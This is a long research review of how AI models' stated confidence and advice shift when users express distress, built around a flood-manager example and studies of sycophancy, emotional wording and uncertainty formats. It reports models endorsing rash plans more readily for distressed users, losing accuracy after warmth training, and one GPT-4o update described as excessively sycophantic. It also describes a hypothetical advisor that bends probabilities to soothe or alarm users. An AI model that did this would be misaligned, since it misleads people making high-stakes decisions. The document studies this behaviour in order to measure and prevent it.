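A paired-prompt test checks whether the probability a model states changes when the user expresses distress. Suppose the flood manager sends an AI model her gauge readings and the rainfall, and asks for the probability that the river will top the embankment tonight. In a second conversation, she sends the same figures and question but adds that she is terrified, that her parents live beside the river and that she needs to hear it will be all right. The model may reasonably answer the second message more gently, but it should give the same probability, because her fear has no effect on the river.

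A test of how AI models answer distressed users works only if the distress isn't itself evidence about the right answer. A patient's panic may be a symptom, and a frightened witness may misread a gauge. Researchers therefore have to add feelings about the facts without changing the facts or casting doubt on them.

The best-known work on emotion and accuracy examines the related question of what happens when developers train a model to be warm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations with chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and compared them with the originals on medical questions, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original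 models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across these tasks.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| A remark about how much was at stake | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

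The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives a larger range in its abstract, 10 to 30 points, but that range doesn't describe the average effect on plain questions. The paper also reports that one warm model, asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, treated the myth as possibly true instead of rejecting it.

Warmth itself probably caused most of the increase in errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies, the error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test. In an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less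 reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported that instructing two models to be warm, instead of training them to be, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

The researchers tested sadness, anger and happiness, and only sadness clearly widened the gap. They did not test fear, which a decision-maker in danger may feel. Telling the models that a lot was at stake made no difference. The figures compare warm models with the originals, so they don't show that sadness makes an ordinary model less accurate. The researchers also did not ask the models for probabilities.

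### Sycophancy in commercial models

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to say what the user wants to hear. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a paired-prompt test of it, using six commercial models without extra training. In each of three scenarios, a user had already settled on a rash decision. One user had about 500 readers, earned $75 a month from essays and wanted to quit an office job to write full time. All the users asked the model to agree, then pushed back, saying they just wanted to hear it would be fine.

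Some users gave the facts calmly over several messages. Others gave the same facts in the same number of messages but also expressed burnout, loneliness or desperation. An automated judge scored how strongly each model endorsed the decision, from 0 to 100. The average score was 18.6 for calm users and 31.5 for distressed ones. Five of the six models endorsed the decision more strongly when users were distressed, by between 10 points (GPT-5.4-mini) and 23 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed it slightly less strongly, but the difference was not statistically significant. Spreading the facts over several messages without any emotion had a smaller effect, which was also not significant.

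However, the score mixes tone with substance. One of its eight items, each rated from 0 to 4, is a supportive tone. A model that went from the coldest to the warmest rating on that item alone would gain 12.5 points, almost the whole average effect. Praise and encouragement also raise the score. A kinder reply to a desperate person isn't sycophantic if it contains the same warnings, and readers can't tell from the total score whether the warnings weakened. Even with distressed users, the average score was well below the middle of the scale.

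In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by scoring recommendations instead of tone. They rewrote patients' messages to sound more emotional, or more hesitant and anxious, and asked doctors and five models whether the patient should stay at home, see a clinician or have a test. On the original messages, GPT-4o agreed with the doctors' majority view 91.7% of the time. With emotional wording, its agreement fell by 10 points and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 16.

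The doctors' recommendations provide a check on whether the rewriting changed the medical facts. When the majority recommendation stayed the same, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points and Qwen's by 13. These figures include rewrites that changed or removed the patient's gender, so they don't isolate the effect of tone. The models were also fairly old by the time the study appeared.

The models Gourabathina tested tended to recommend more unnecessary care than doctors did, and rewording often made this worse. The models Shin tested became more encouraging about risky plans. Distress doesn't seem to push models consistently towards either caution or optimism. One explanation is that they lean towards what the user seems to want, which may be an appointment for a worried patient or permission to quit for a desperate writer. But this is only a guess, because the two studies used different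 models and tasks.

Becker's Hospital Review reports that in Jackson and Ancker's study, anxious wording and severe medical situations made models more likely to avoid numerical answers and to give longer, more readable replies. An anxious patient may therefore get a longer reply with less information to base a decision on.

There is a little evidence about stated confidence itself. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding a short remark about the user's attitude, such as criticism or approval, raised models' stated confidence and made it correspond less closely to their token probabilities. This shows that a remark irrelevant to the question can change a model's stated confidence, though the remarks tested did not express distress.

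Emotional language can disrupt reasoning as well. In an example from *TEMPER* (2026), a small model correctly multiplied 8 children by 7 rows by 5 schools, but skipped a step when the problem was rewritten to describe the children as "trembling figures". Some of the rewritten problems are also harder to follow, which may explain part of the effect.

### Asking again and again

A frightened person may ask a chatbot the same question many times. In obsessive-compulsive disorder, reassurance briefly relieves anxiety but strengthens the obsession, so the person soon asks again. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* argues that a chatbot's speed, patience and agreeableness can feed this cycle. It proposes treatments, such as monitoring patients' AI use and helping them tolerate distress, but notes that nobody has evaluated them. *Use of Generic Large Language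 Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a survey at a German outpatient clinic, found that patients with anxiety disorders used chatbots more than other patients did and more often reported finding them helpful in a crisis. It leaves open whether this use reinforces reassurance-seeking.

*Position* (2025) categorizes chatbots' replies to health anxiety and distinguishes accurately saying that a risk is low from telling the user not to worry. It says that telling the user not to worry may harm recovery, as may needless advice to see a doctor or keep checking symptoms. The distinction also matters in emergencies, because a low risk may still be worth acting on.

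Random variation between answers could make repeated asking worse. If a model gives an alarming answer to a harmless symptom one time in ten, someone who asks in ten separate conversations has a 65% chance of seeing at least one. Someone hoping for good news can also keep asking until they get it. Researchers could ask a model for the same probability ten times in one conversation, expressing more distress each time but adding no new evidence, and see whether its estimate drifts. The estimate should change when there is new evidence, such as when a flood manager asks again because the gauge has risen.

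### A paired test for emergencies

Nobody appears to have published a paired-prompt test that asks a model for a probability in a crisis. The closest studies measured whether models endorsed everyday decisions, what they recommended on yes-or-no medical questions, or whether they avoided numbers. None seems to have varied how long the user had to decide, so the effect of a deadline on a model's expressed confidence is also unknown.

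The test would be cheap because it needs few runs. If a model's stated probability has a standard deviation of 10 points from one run to the next, about 63 runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 5 points. A model that always answered 50% would pass this paired test but be useless, so researchers would also need to check the stated probabilities against what happened. Past floods would make good cases because their outcomes are known, provided that the model couldn't recognise them.

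The test should include some distressed users who hope to hear that the embankment will hold and others who want permission to evacuate. If a model lowered its estimate of the chance of flooding by 10 points for the first group and raised it by 10 for the second, the average across all distressed users would not change.

Some test runs should also supply the facts piecemeal, as would happen in a real emergency. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) simulates patients who describe the same illness with different emotional tones, levels of education and fluency. Models were 13 to 39 percentage points less accurate at diagnosis when they had to question the patient than when they saw the full record, while the patient's level of education shifted accuracy by 7 or 8 points. A frightened manager who leaves out a gauge reading could therefore get a worse forecast even if her fear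 doesn't sway the model, and a test that always supplied every fact would not detect this.

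## Trials of ways to tell decision-makers how sure an advisor is

A well-calibrated probability is useful only if it helps the person who receives it decide better. Researchers have tried several ways of telling people how sure an advisor is, including percentages, hedges, general warnings, declining to answer, and showing several advisors who may disagree. Trust and behaviour can move in opposite directions, so the best trials record what people decided as well as how much they said they trusted the advisor.

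### Numbers and words

In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan because this offered "the best prospect for success". He didn't say how good that prospect was. Many officials prefer such vagueness because they fear that a figure like 65% would look more scientific than it is. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to express likelihood in percentages.

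If numbers do create a false impression of rigour, officials who see them should be more willing to act and less willing to wait for more information. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them senior US military officers. The officials read about proposed operations, such as a hostage rescue, and rated their support for acting and for waiting on separate seven-point scales. Some saw the odds in words and others as percentages. In the hostage scenario, analysts thought it "very likely" (80%), "likely" (65%) or an "even chance" (50%) that the hostages were at the suspected location.

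One group of 199 officials read only the middle version of the hostage scenario. Their support for the raid averaged 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers, so the numbers seem to have made these officials more cautious.

The effect was much weaker among the other 208 officials, who read three different scenarios. Numbers reduced their support for acting by only 0.10 points on average, which was not statistically significant. Support fell significantly in only one of the nine combinations of scenario and odds, the middle version of the hostage rescue. Among 1,458 members of the public, numbers reduced support by 0.45 points. The fear that numbers make people rash therefore looks mistaken, but the evidence that they make officials more cautious comes mainly from a single scenario.

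The caution may simply reflect what readers thought the words meant. If an officer takes "likely" to mean 75%, he should be less keen on the raid when he sees 65% instead, and Directive 203 allows both readings. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because "even chance" leaves little room for interpretation, yet the public's support for the raid also fell by 0.78 points in the version that gave 50% instead, though that version may also have contained other odds.

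None of the scenarios had a right answer, so the trial can't show whether anyone made better decisions. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that acting on incomplete information is sometimes best. A flood manager who responds to a forecast of "30%" by asking for another may use up the time she needs to evacuate the neighbourhood.

Giving estimates as numbers also affects the people who give them. In a second experiment, officials and members of the public judged how likely it was that various statements were true, such as that Russia's economy grew in 2014. People who answered in percentages were more overconfident than people who chose from a list of phrases, especially if they were poor judges to begin with. This is possibly because someone who wants to leave room for doubt may start at 100% and come down only to 95%, but might choose "very likely" from a list, which covers much lower probabilities.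 Training may help. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

An agency that insists on using words to express probability can base their definitions on evidence about what people take them to mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) did this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, and readers understood their definitions better than the official scales of American and British intelligence. The study measured comprehension, and people who understand a forecast may still make a bad decision. Printing the percentage next to the word would remove most of the ambiguity without any new definitions.

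### Hedges and general warnings

An AI model can also express doubt by starting an answer with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but". *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which first-person hedges reduced over-reliance when people were looking up information. This is consistent with the sports studies, in which advisors lost credit when they said they were not sure.

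Lower reliance is an improvement only if the AI hedges answers that readers are better off not following. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A reader follows 90% of its plain answers and 60% of its hedged ones, and she is right half the time when she doesn't follow the AI. If the AI never hedges, she can expect 68 correct answers. If it hedges 30 answers at random, she can expect only about 66. If 24 of the 30 hedged answers are wrong, she can expect about 71.

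Many chatbots show the same warning whatever the question, which is even less informative. In Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, 200 people planned four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat, and could ask for a plan written by ChatGPT. They saw a warning that AI systems can make mistakes and a suggestion to check important information. The researchers had removed a key step from each of the AI's plans. People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed key information.

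Everyone saw the warning, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it helped a little. It didn't solve the problem or show readers where to look. In a second study, Colombatto and colleagues randomly chose which of 300 people would receive advice. Receiving it raised people's confidence in the AI and in themselves, so someone with an incomplete plan could end up more confident in it than someone who had worked alone would be in theirs.

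### Advice that is sometimes withheld

An AI that declines to answer when it is unsure gives fewer wrong answers, but it may change how people treat the answers it does give. In the experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. They picked an option, saw the AI's advice and could then switch. The AI advised some participants every time. Others learned that it would give advice only when this was likely to help, and they saw the message "No advice available" on two decisions.

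On the last two decisions, everyone received a recommendation to switch to a different option. The table shows how often they accepted it:

| How participants rated themselves | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Expert in finance (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Less expert (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention affected the self-rated experts significantly more than the others, whose small decline could be due to chance. With the same mix of users, overall acceptance was about 64% for both versions of the AI, so a company that looked only at the average would conclude that abstention had no effect on its users.

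Abstention seems to have kept experts more willing to accept the AI's advice. When the AI advised every time, acceptance among experts whose first choice was poor fell from 57% to 41% over the session. When it sometimes abstained, their acceptance went from 61% to 67%. The researchers think that experts get tired of comparing every recommendation with their own opinion. Experts did report less mental effort when the AI abstained, but the researchers estimated that this explained only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

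Also, when one group's AI abstained, the other group's AI recommended an alternative, even to people who had already chosen well. This may have annoyed experts, but it is probably not the main cause, because the researchers found no link between the number of disagreements an expert experienced and later acceptance.

The AI's advice was always sound in this experiment, so accepting it could never make a decision worse. The AI also abstained at random, whereas a real system would be designed to abstain on questions it was likely to get wrong, and would still make some mistakes when it did give advice. We therefore can't tell whether abstention makes experts better at recognising good advice or just more willing to accept any advice.

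People's reactions depended on how expert they believed they were, rather than how well they actually chose. If fear makes an experienced flood manager doubt her own judgement, she may react more like the people who considered themselves less expert, and the AI's restraint may not help keep her listening. This is speculative, because nobody in the experiment was afraid.

### Several AI advisors

A decision-maker who doubts one AI model can ask others. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 260 online workers make 50 predictions each, with advice from one, three or five simple AI models. Depending on the group, they predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in about 1994, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. Each model was right in 35 of the 50 cases and briefly explained each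 prediction.

People were right 70.6% of the time on the income task with one AI and 73.7% with three. Median accuracy on the dating task rose from 64% to 68%. Accuracy on the reoffending task did not improve significantly, and people did not do significantly better with five AIs than with one on any task.

Simple probability helps explain why extra advisors soon stop being useful. If each AI is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, three that all agree are right about 93% of the time. But a majority of two to one, or three to two, is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single AI. With a three-to-two split, the reader has therefore read four more explanations without learning anything more about the answer. When the five AIs split this way on incomes, people's confidence fell from 3.8 to 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and their accuracy did not significantly improve.

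Agreement deserves less weight if the advisors share their mistakes, and the models in this experiment had all learned from the same 500 examples.

The next table covers cases in which most of a panel of three disagreed with a participant's first answer:

| Task | Switched to a correct majority: all three agreed | Switched to a correct majority: one dissented | Kept a correct first answer: all three agreed | Kept a correct first answer: one dissented |
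|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When one AI dissented, people were better at resisting a wrong majority but also more likely to reject a correct one. Overall, they got the right answer in 47% to 51% of these cases when one AI dissented, compared with 53% to 57% when all three agreed. Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority views because they encourage reflection. Dissent seems to have made people rely less on the AIs, but these results give no sign that it helped them tell good advice from bad. The AIs probably disagreed more often on difficult cases, which would lower accuracy when one dissented.

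Some participants felt social pressure from the AIs, and one wrote that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring". The researchers gave the three AIs faces, names and a conversational style for another 88 people, but these additions made no significant difference to accuracy.

### When disclosure backfires

Some advisors sound surer than they should because they profit when people follow their advice. A common remedy is to make them disclose that they profit. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain tested this in six experiments with 585 pairs of strangers. In each pair, one person recommended one of two dice rolls to the other. Roll A had better prizes, and over 90% of people preferred it when they had no advisor. But in almost every pair, the advisor won something only if the other person chose roll B. Some advisors had to write this on the form they gave the other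 person.

The table shows how often people took the worse roll when their advisor recommended it:

| Experiment | Situation | Took the worse roll |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advisor said nothing about the conflict | 53% |
| | Advisor disclosed it | 81% |
| 2 (larger prizes) | Advisor said nothing | 36% |
| | Advisor disclosed it | 82% |
| 3 | Researchers disclosed it | 52% |
| | Advisor disclosed it | 84% |
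| 4 | Researchers disclosed it without the advisor knowing | 47% |
| | Researchers disclosed it and the advisor knew | 72% |
| | Advisor disclosed it | 92% |
| 5 (all disclosed by the advisor) | Chose in front of the advisor | 88% |
| | Same people, after a private chance to change their minds | 50% |
| | Chose in private from the start | 59% |
| 6 (advisor knew about a hidden prize) | Advisor said nothing | 64% |
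| | Advisor disclosed it | 87% |

In the first experiment, when advisors disclosed what they stood to gain, people's trust in them fell from 3.35 to 2.86 out of 5, but people became much more likely to follow the bad advice. They felt uncomfortable turning down an advisor who had just told them about his interest. They didn't rate the advisors who disclosed as more honest, and they were less pleased with their own choices, so gratitude for the advisor's honesty doesn't explain the effect. Measuring only trust would have wrongly suggested that disclosure protected them.

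This pressure may be weaker with an AI model, which has no prize to lose and can't look disappointed, though Sah and colleagues did not test machines. It is easier to imagine a flood manager feeling the pressure if a consultant who earns a commission on the forecasting system is standing beside her when she decides whether to act on its forecast. Admitting doubt also differs from admitting a financial interest, because "I'm only 60% sure" is not a request for a favour.

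Disclosure can also make an advisor more persuasive. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that this could happen when readers took a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise. The effect weakened when they thought carefully about what the disclosure meant. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Rose and colleagues, 2019) found that telling patients about physicians' financial ties to the healthcare industry made them more aware of those ties, but did not change their trust or their likelihood of attending an appointment.

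### What a hurried reader can use

None of these researchers appears to have frightened participants or given them a deadline, although others may have. The blogger study is the closest evidence, because people in a hurry are less likely to think carefully about a disclosure. Any ranking of these formats for emergencies is therefore an inference from how much time and thought each one needs.

Adults typically read about 240 words a minute. The pathologists who had ten seconds per image could have read about 40 words if they hadn't also needed to look at the image. The flood manager would need about two minutes, a tenth of her time, to read five AI explanations of 100 words each, but only a second or two to read "30% chance of flooding".

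The position of a warning probably matters as much as its length. A frightened or hurried reader who stops early, as Keinan's students did, could easily miss a caveat at the end of an answer. A percentage in the same sentence as the forecast is harder to miss. A hedge at the start is also hard to miss, but it doesn't show whether the chance of error is 10% or 60%.

A single percentage therefore seems the most likely of these formats to work when people are in a hurry. But the manager still has to know how high the chance of flooding must be before an evacuation is worthwhile. If she has never thought about that, a precise figure may just make her want more information, as it did for the officials who read about the hostage rescue.

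A separate label for analytic confidence is short but easy to misunderstand. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, observe that even analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define "confidence" when it means something other than probability. An advisor who says "30%, but the upstream gauge has failed" instead of "30%, low confidence" uses only a few more words and tells the manager what is wrong.

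"No advice available" is quick to read, but it leaves the manager with the whole problem and less time to solve it. With a panel of AIs, she can quickly take in a vote of three to nothing, but if the vote is split, she has to go back to the explanations. Protecting her from a conflicted advisor may take even longer. In the dice experiments, some people accepted a bad recommendation from an advisor who had disclosed a conflict of interest, and 43% of them changed their minds when they could reconsider alone. A manager with twenty minutes may not have time to do that.

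## How an AI advisor should speak to a decision-maker under stress

A clear format doesn't help if the advisor changes the number to suit the listener. Suppose an AI advisor puts the chance of flooding at 30%. The flood manager then writes that she is terrified, and the advisor replies that the embankment will almost certainly hold, although nothing about the river has changed. This is exploiting, which means expressing more confidence because the decision-maker is frightened or will approve.

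Amplifying means answering each renewed worry with a stronger assurance. If a manager asks three times about the chance of flooding and the advisor says 30%, then 15%, then 5%, with no new gauge reading, she may call off an evacuation that the first answer justified.

If frightened people rate comforting answers higher, a company that trains a model on those ratings may unintentionally teach it to exploit fear. An advisor should express the same confidence to a frightened person as it would to a calm person with the same facts, which testers can check by comparing its answers to paired prompts.

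An advisor can also exploit stress with good intentions. An advisor who worries that the manager will freeze might tell her that the river will definitely flood when the real chance is 30%. Such warnings will be false seven times out of ten, and she will learn to ignore them.

### L'Aquila, 2009

In early 2009, a series of small tremors worried people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. A panel of experts, the Major Risks Commission, met on 31 March to discuss them. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, said the tremors posed no danger. On 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake destroyed tens of thousands of buildings, according to Science Media Centre's *Italy quake experts cleared of manslaughter*, and killed more than 300 people.

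In October 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six other experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. According to Physics World, the judge, Marco Billi, wrote that they had taken a "conscious and uncritical" part in a "media operation" ordered by Guido Bertolaso, the head of the agency. In November 2014, an appeal court cleared the other six and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. A year later, Italy's highest court confirmed the six acquittals and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, 2015). In 2016, another court acquitted Bertolaso, whom prosecutors had accused of giving unwarranted assurances (ANSA, 2016).

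These courts were deciding who had committed a crime, not whether the reassurance was bad advice. The case also can't show how many people died because of the reassurance. For that, we would need to know how many stayed indoors because of it and would otherwise have left. The scientists' lawyers argued at the appeal that no one had proved a clear causal link, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*.

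The case does show that "no danger" is a much stronger claim than "unlikely". Suppose the tremors had raised the chance of a destructive earthquake that week to 1 in 1,000. An expert could truthfully have said that such an earthquake was unlikely, and evacuating the whole city might have cost too much. But someone in a fragile old house might still have chosen to sleep elsewhere for a few nights. Being told there was no danger would have made even that small precaution seem pointless.

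An advisor who can go to prison for false reassurance but not for false alarms has a reason to warn about everything. AI companies that fear lawsuits have a similar incentive. Telling every worried user to evacuate would be no more useful than telling them all to relax.

### Advice for officials in a crisis

*CERC* (2014), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's manual on speaking to the public in emergencies, tells officials not to over-reassure. They should say what they know, what they don't know and how they are finding out more, and promise only what they can deliver. A flood official, for example, can promise to do everything possible to limit the damage, but not that everyone's home will stay dry. Officials should also accept that people are afraid and give them something useful to do, because acting can restore a sense of control.

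CDC's *Crisis Emergency Risk Communication Checklist* recommends aiming for "calm concern". *Effective COVID-19 Crisis Communication* adds that over-reassurance makes frightened people feel abandoned and alone with their fear, which frightens them more. If so, stronger assurances may not even comfort the manager. Each one could leave her feeling less understood and lead her to ask again.

This advice sounds right, but it rests more on professional judgement than on experiments. The CDC cites research for several statements about how people take in information during a crisis, such as that they tend to believe the first message they hear, but none for its warning that reassurance can backfire. Much of the advice closely resembles that of Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant who wrote three articles for a CDC training disc. In one of them, *Dilemmas in Emergency Communication Policy*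 (2003), Sandman says that not everyone agrees with him and that his advice may be unwise as well as unattractive. The Covid-19 guide is also on his website. The agreement between the three documents therefore provides less support than it appears to, because they seem to share a source.

The CDC's account of how people behave in a crisis also fits the popular claim poorly. It describes them checking other television channels, phoning relatives and watching whether the neighbours leave. They may prefer a familiar source to an expert one, even when the familiar source is wrong. Sandman's view is closer to the claim. He thinks a confident manner inspires trust in people who feel extremely dependent, such as patients in a medical crisis, but backfires badly when something goes wrong.

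### OpenAI's rules

In the October version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models that the facts in an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases the question. A model that followed this rule would not exploit a user's fear. OpenAI also forbids white lies. In one example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. OpenAI counts "I'm sure she'll forgive you" as a violation because the model would be lying to reduce his anxiety.

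A separate OpenAI rule bars its models from any relationship that weakens a user's ties to other people. This matters for someone who keeps asking a chatbot for assurance when a colleague is in the next room. Nobody can override this rule, but a company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can override the rules against lying and flattery with explicit instructions. The rules therefore protect users more firmly against emotional dependence than against false comfort, although OpenAI notes that misleading people with a model's output may break its usage policies.

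OpenAI's main rule on uncertainty is that a model should express it whenever it would, or should, influence what the user does, and more explicitly when the stakes are high. By default, the model should use phrases such as "I think" or "it might be", and give percentages only on request. OpenAI cites no evidence for this default. It probably suits most conversations, but "it might flood" is too vague for the manager to act on. The default is a guideline that context can override, so a model could reasonably give her a percentage even if she hasn't asked for one.

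OpenAI also ranks possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This ranking is hard to apply to forecasts, because a forecast of a 30% chance of flooding is neither right nor wrong if the river stays within its banks.

OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, and according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 version has a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

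According to the same notes, an update in March 2026 reduced unnecessary caveats in response to users' feedback. Many caveats are padding, and cutting those helps a hurried reader. But users may also dislike caveats that should have changed their minds. OpenAI could check whether the update removed any of these by measuring how often the answers that lost caveats were wrong.

### Firm about the action, unsure about the flood

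An advisor can give the manager a clear recommendation without claiming to know whether the river will flood. Suppose evacuating the neighbourhood costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100 if the river floods. If the chance of flooding is p, staying costs 100 × p on average, so evacuating is worthwhile when p is above 10 / 100, or 10%.

The advisor's estimate is 30%, but the upstream gauge has failed, and a reading from it could move the estimate anywhere from 15% to 50%. The table shows the average cost of each choice, including a case where evacuating costs 25.

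| Chance of flooding | Stay | Evacuate at a cost of 10 | Evacuate at a cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| 30% | 30 | 10 | 25 |
| 50% | 50 | 10 | 25 |

When evacuating costs 10, it is the better choice across the whole range. The advisor can be almost certain about the recommendation while being quite unsure about the flood, and could write:

> Evacuate now. There is about a 30% chance that the river will top the embankment tonight. The embankment will probably hold, but evacuating makes sense at any risk above 10%. The upstream gauge has failed. Don't wait for it, because a reading could only move the estimate to somewhere between 15% and 50%.

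This takes about 15 seconds to read. The last sentence matters because the manager could otherwise take a firm "evacuate" to mean that a flood is nearly certain. It also helps her trust the next warning, because if the embankment holds, as it will seven times out of ten, the advisor will have told her that this was likely.

When evacuating costs 25, the threshold is 25%, which falls inside the range. The advisor should then name the fact that would settle the question and the time left to learn it. Suppose it is 6.40 in the evening and the manager has until 7.00 to decide:

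> Get ready to evacuate, but don't give the order yet. There is about a 30% chance that the river will top the embankment tonight, and evacuating makes sense above 25%. The upstream gauge should settle it. A low reading would cut the chance to about 15%, and a high one would raise it to about 50%. The engineer expects the gauge to be working by 6.50, and you have until 7.00 to decide. If there is still no reading at 7.00, evacuate.

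The final instruction follows from the estimate, since 30% is above 25%. It also stops her from waiting for a reading that may never come.

If the reading will move the estimate to either 15% or 50%, the chance of a high reading must be about 43%, because the two possible estimates average 30%. Evacuating now costs 25. If the manager waits, she pays 25 after a high reading and an average of 15 after a low one, or about 19 overall. Waiting is therefore better unless the late start would add more than about 13 to the cost of evacuating.

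The manager or her emergency service should decide how bad each mistake would be, ideally in a quiet year, because that means weighing lives against disruption. OpenAI tells its models not to make big personal decisions for users, such as whether to leave a partner. An advisor that applies a threshold the service has already chosen respects that principle. If there is no threshold, the advisor can state the condition that would justify evacuating: "Evacuate if a needless evacuation would be less than 30% as bad as a flood with everyone still at home."

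The calculation also assumes that evacuating prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only 80 out of 100, the threshold rises from 10% to 12.5%.

Sandman similarly wants leaders to be decisive and unsure at once, and to express their uncertainty as forcefully as their recommendation. He also advises making the content of a message more tentative than its tone. This is a consultant's judgement, and nobody appears to have tested messages like the two above on frightened people.

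An AI advisor should not follow his further advice to err on the alarming side when a risk is unclear. He argues that a source loses more credibility by underestimating a danger than by overestimating it. But the manager's threshold for evacuating already accounts for a flood being worse than a needless evacuation, so an advisor who also raises the estimate counts that difference twice. If the real estimate is 5% and the advisor says 15% to be safe, a manager with a threshold of 10% will evacuate, paying 10 to avoid an average loss of 5.

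### When caution does harm

Hedging takes time to read and may delay action. Sandman offers a model statement for officials who don't yet know what has happened. It lists the most likely explanation, two alternatives, four that they have ruled out and four that are unlikely but possible, and takes about half a minute to read even without the reasons filled in. That may suit a press conference, but it would suit someone who has to act at once poorly. The CDC warns that people under intense stress miss nuances and remember less. Both flood messages therefore start with the action and include only doubts relevant to the decision.

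A stronger objection is that as AI models improve, ignoring them may become a bigger mistake than trusting them too much. Suppose the manager and a good model disagree 100 times and the model is right 90 times. If she always follows it, she makes 10 errors. If cautious wording leads her to reject its advice in 30 random cases, she makes 34 errors, 27 by rejecting good advice and 7 by following bad advice.

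This is a good argument against vague hedging, but it doesn't justify exaggeration. A well-calibrated model that is right 90% of the time can say it is 90% sure, so its expressed confidence will rise as it gets better. If people still ignore it, the emergency service can show them its record. Sandman himself thinks sounding less confident than you are is just as bad as sounding too confident.

The manager should also be able to overrule a very good model when she has relevant information it didn't use. If she can see water coming through a crack in the embankment, a forecast based on gauges and rainfall is missing the most important fact. An advisor can make such gaps easier to notice by briefly naming its main inputs.

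Learning how an AI advisor works in the middle of a crisis would take far longer. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, describe a workshop in which experts discussed an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan. When offered a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military options, the experts immediately wanted to know more about the system and to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that AI could slow decisions down. The experts were not eager to defer to the AI, but none of them faced a real crisis.

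### Adapting to a frightened user

Some AI products already change their behaviour when a user seems distressed. In 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT was directing conversations with signs of acute distress to models trained to calm the conversation and suggest sources of help. OpenAI designed this for mental health crises, but a similar system could detect when an emergency manager is frightened or rushed.

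An AI advisor that detects stress in a decision-maker could help her by giving the shorter answer a hurried person needs, but it would also be better placed to exploit her fear. A sensible limit is to let signs of stress change the length, order and warmth of an answer, but never the probability, the threshold or any fact that could change the decision. The system will sometimes mistake a blunt user for a frightened one, but under this limit the mistake does little harm, because the user gets the same probability in a shorter and kinder answer.

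No published study seems to have tested whether adapting to stress in this way improves decisions. The limit also leaves some hard cases, because an advisor can influence people a great deal through emphasis alone. Sandman describes an American rule that made chemical plants tell their neighbours about the worst accident they could have. Neighbours became more worried when companies called such an accident too unlikely to worry about, but soon dismissed the danger as remote when companies kept stressing how many people it could kill. He recommends the second approach for calming people.

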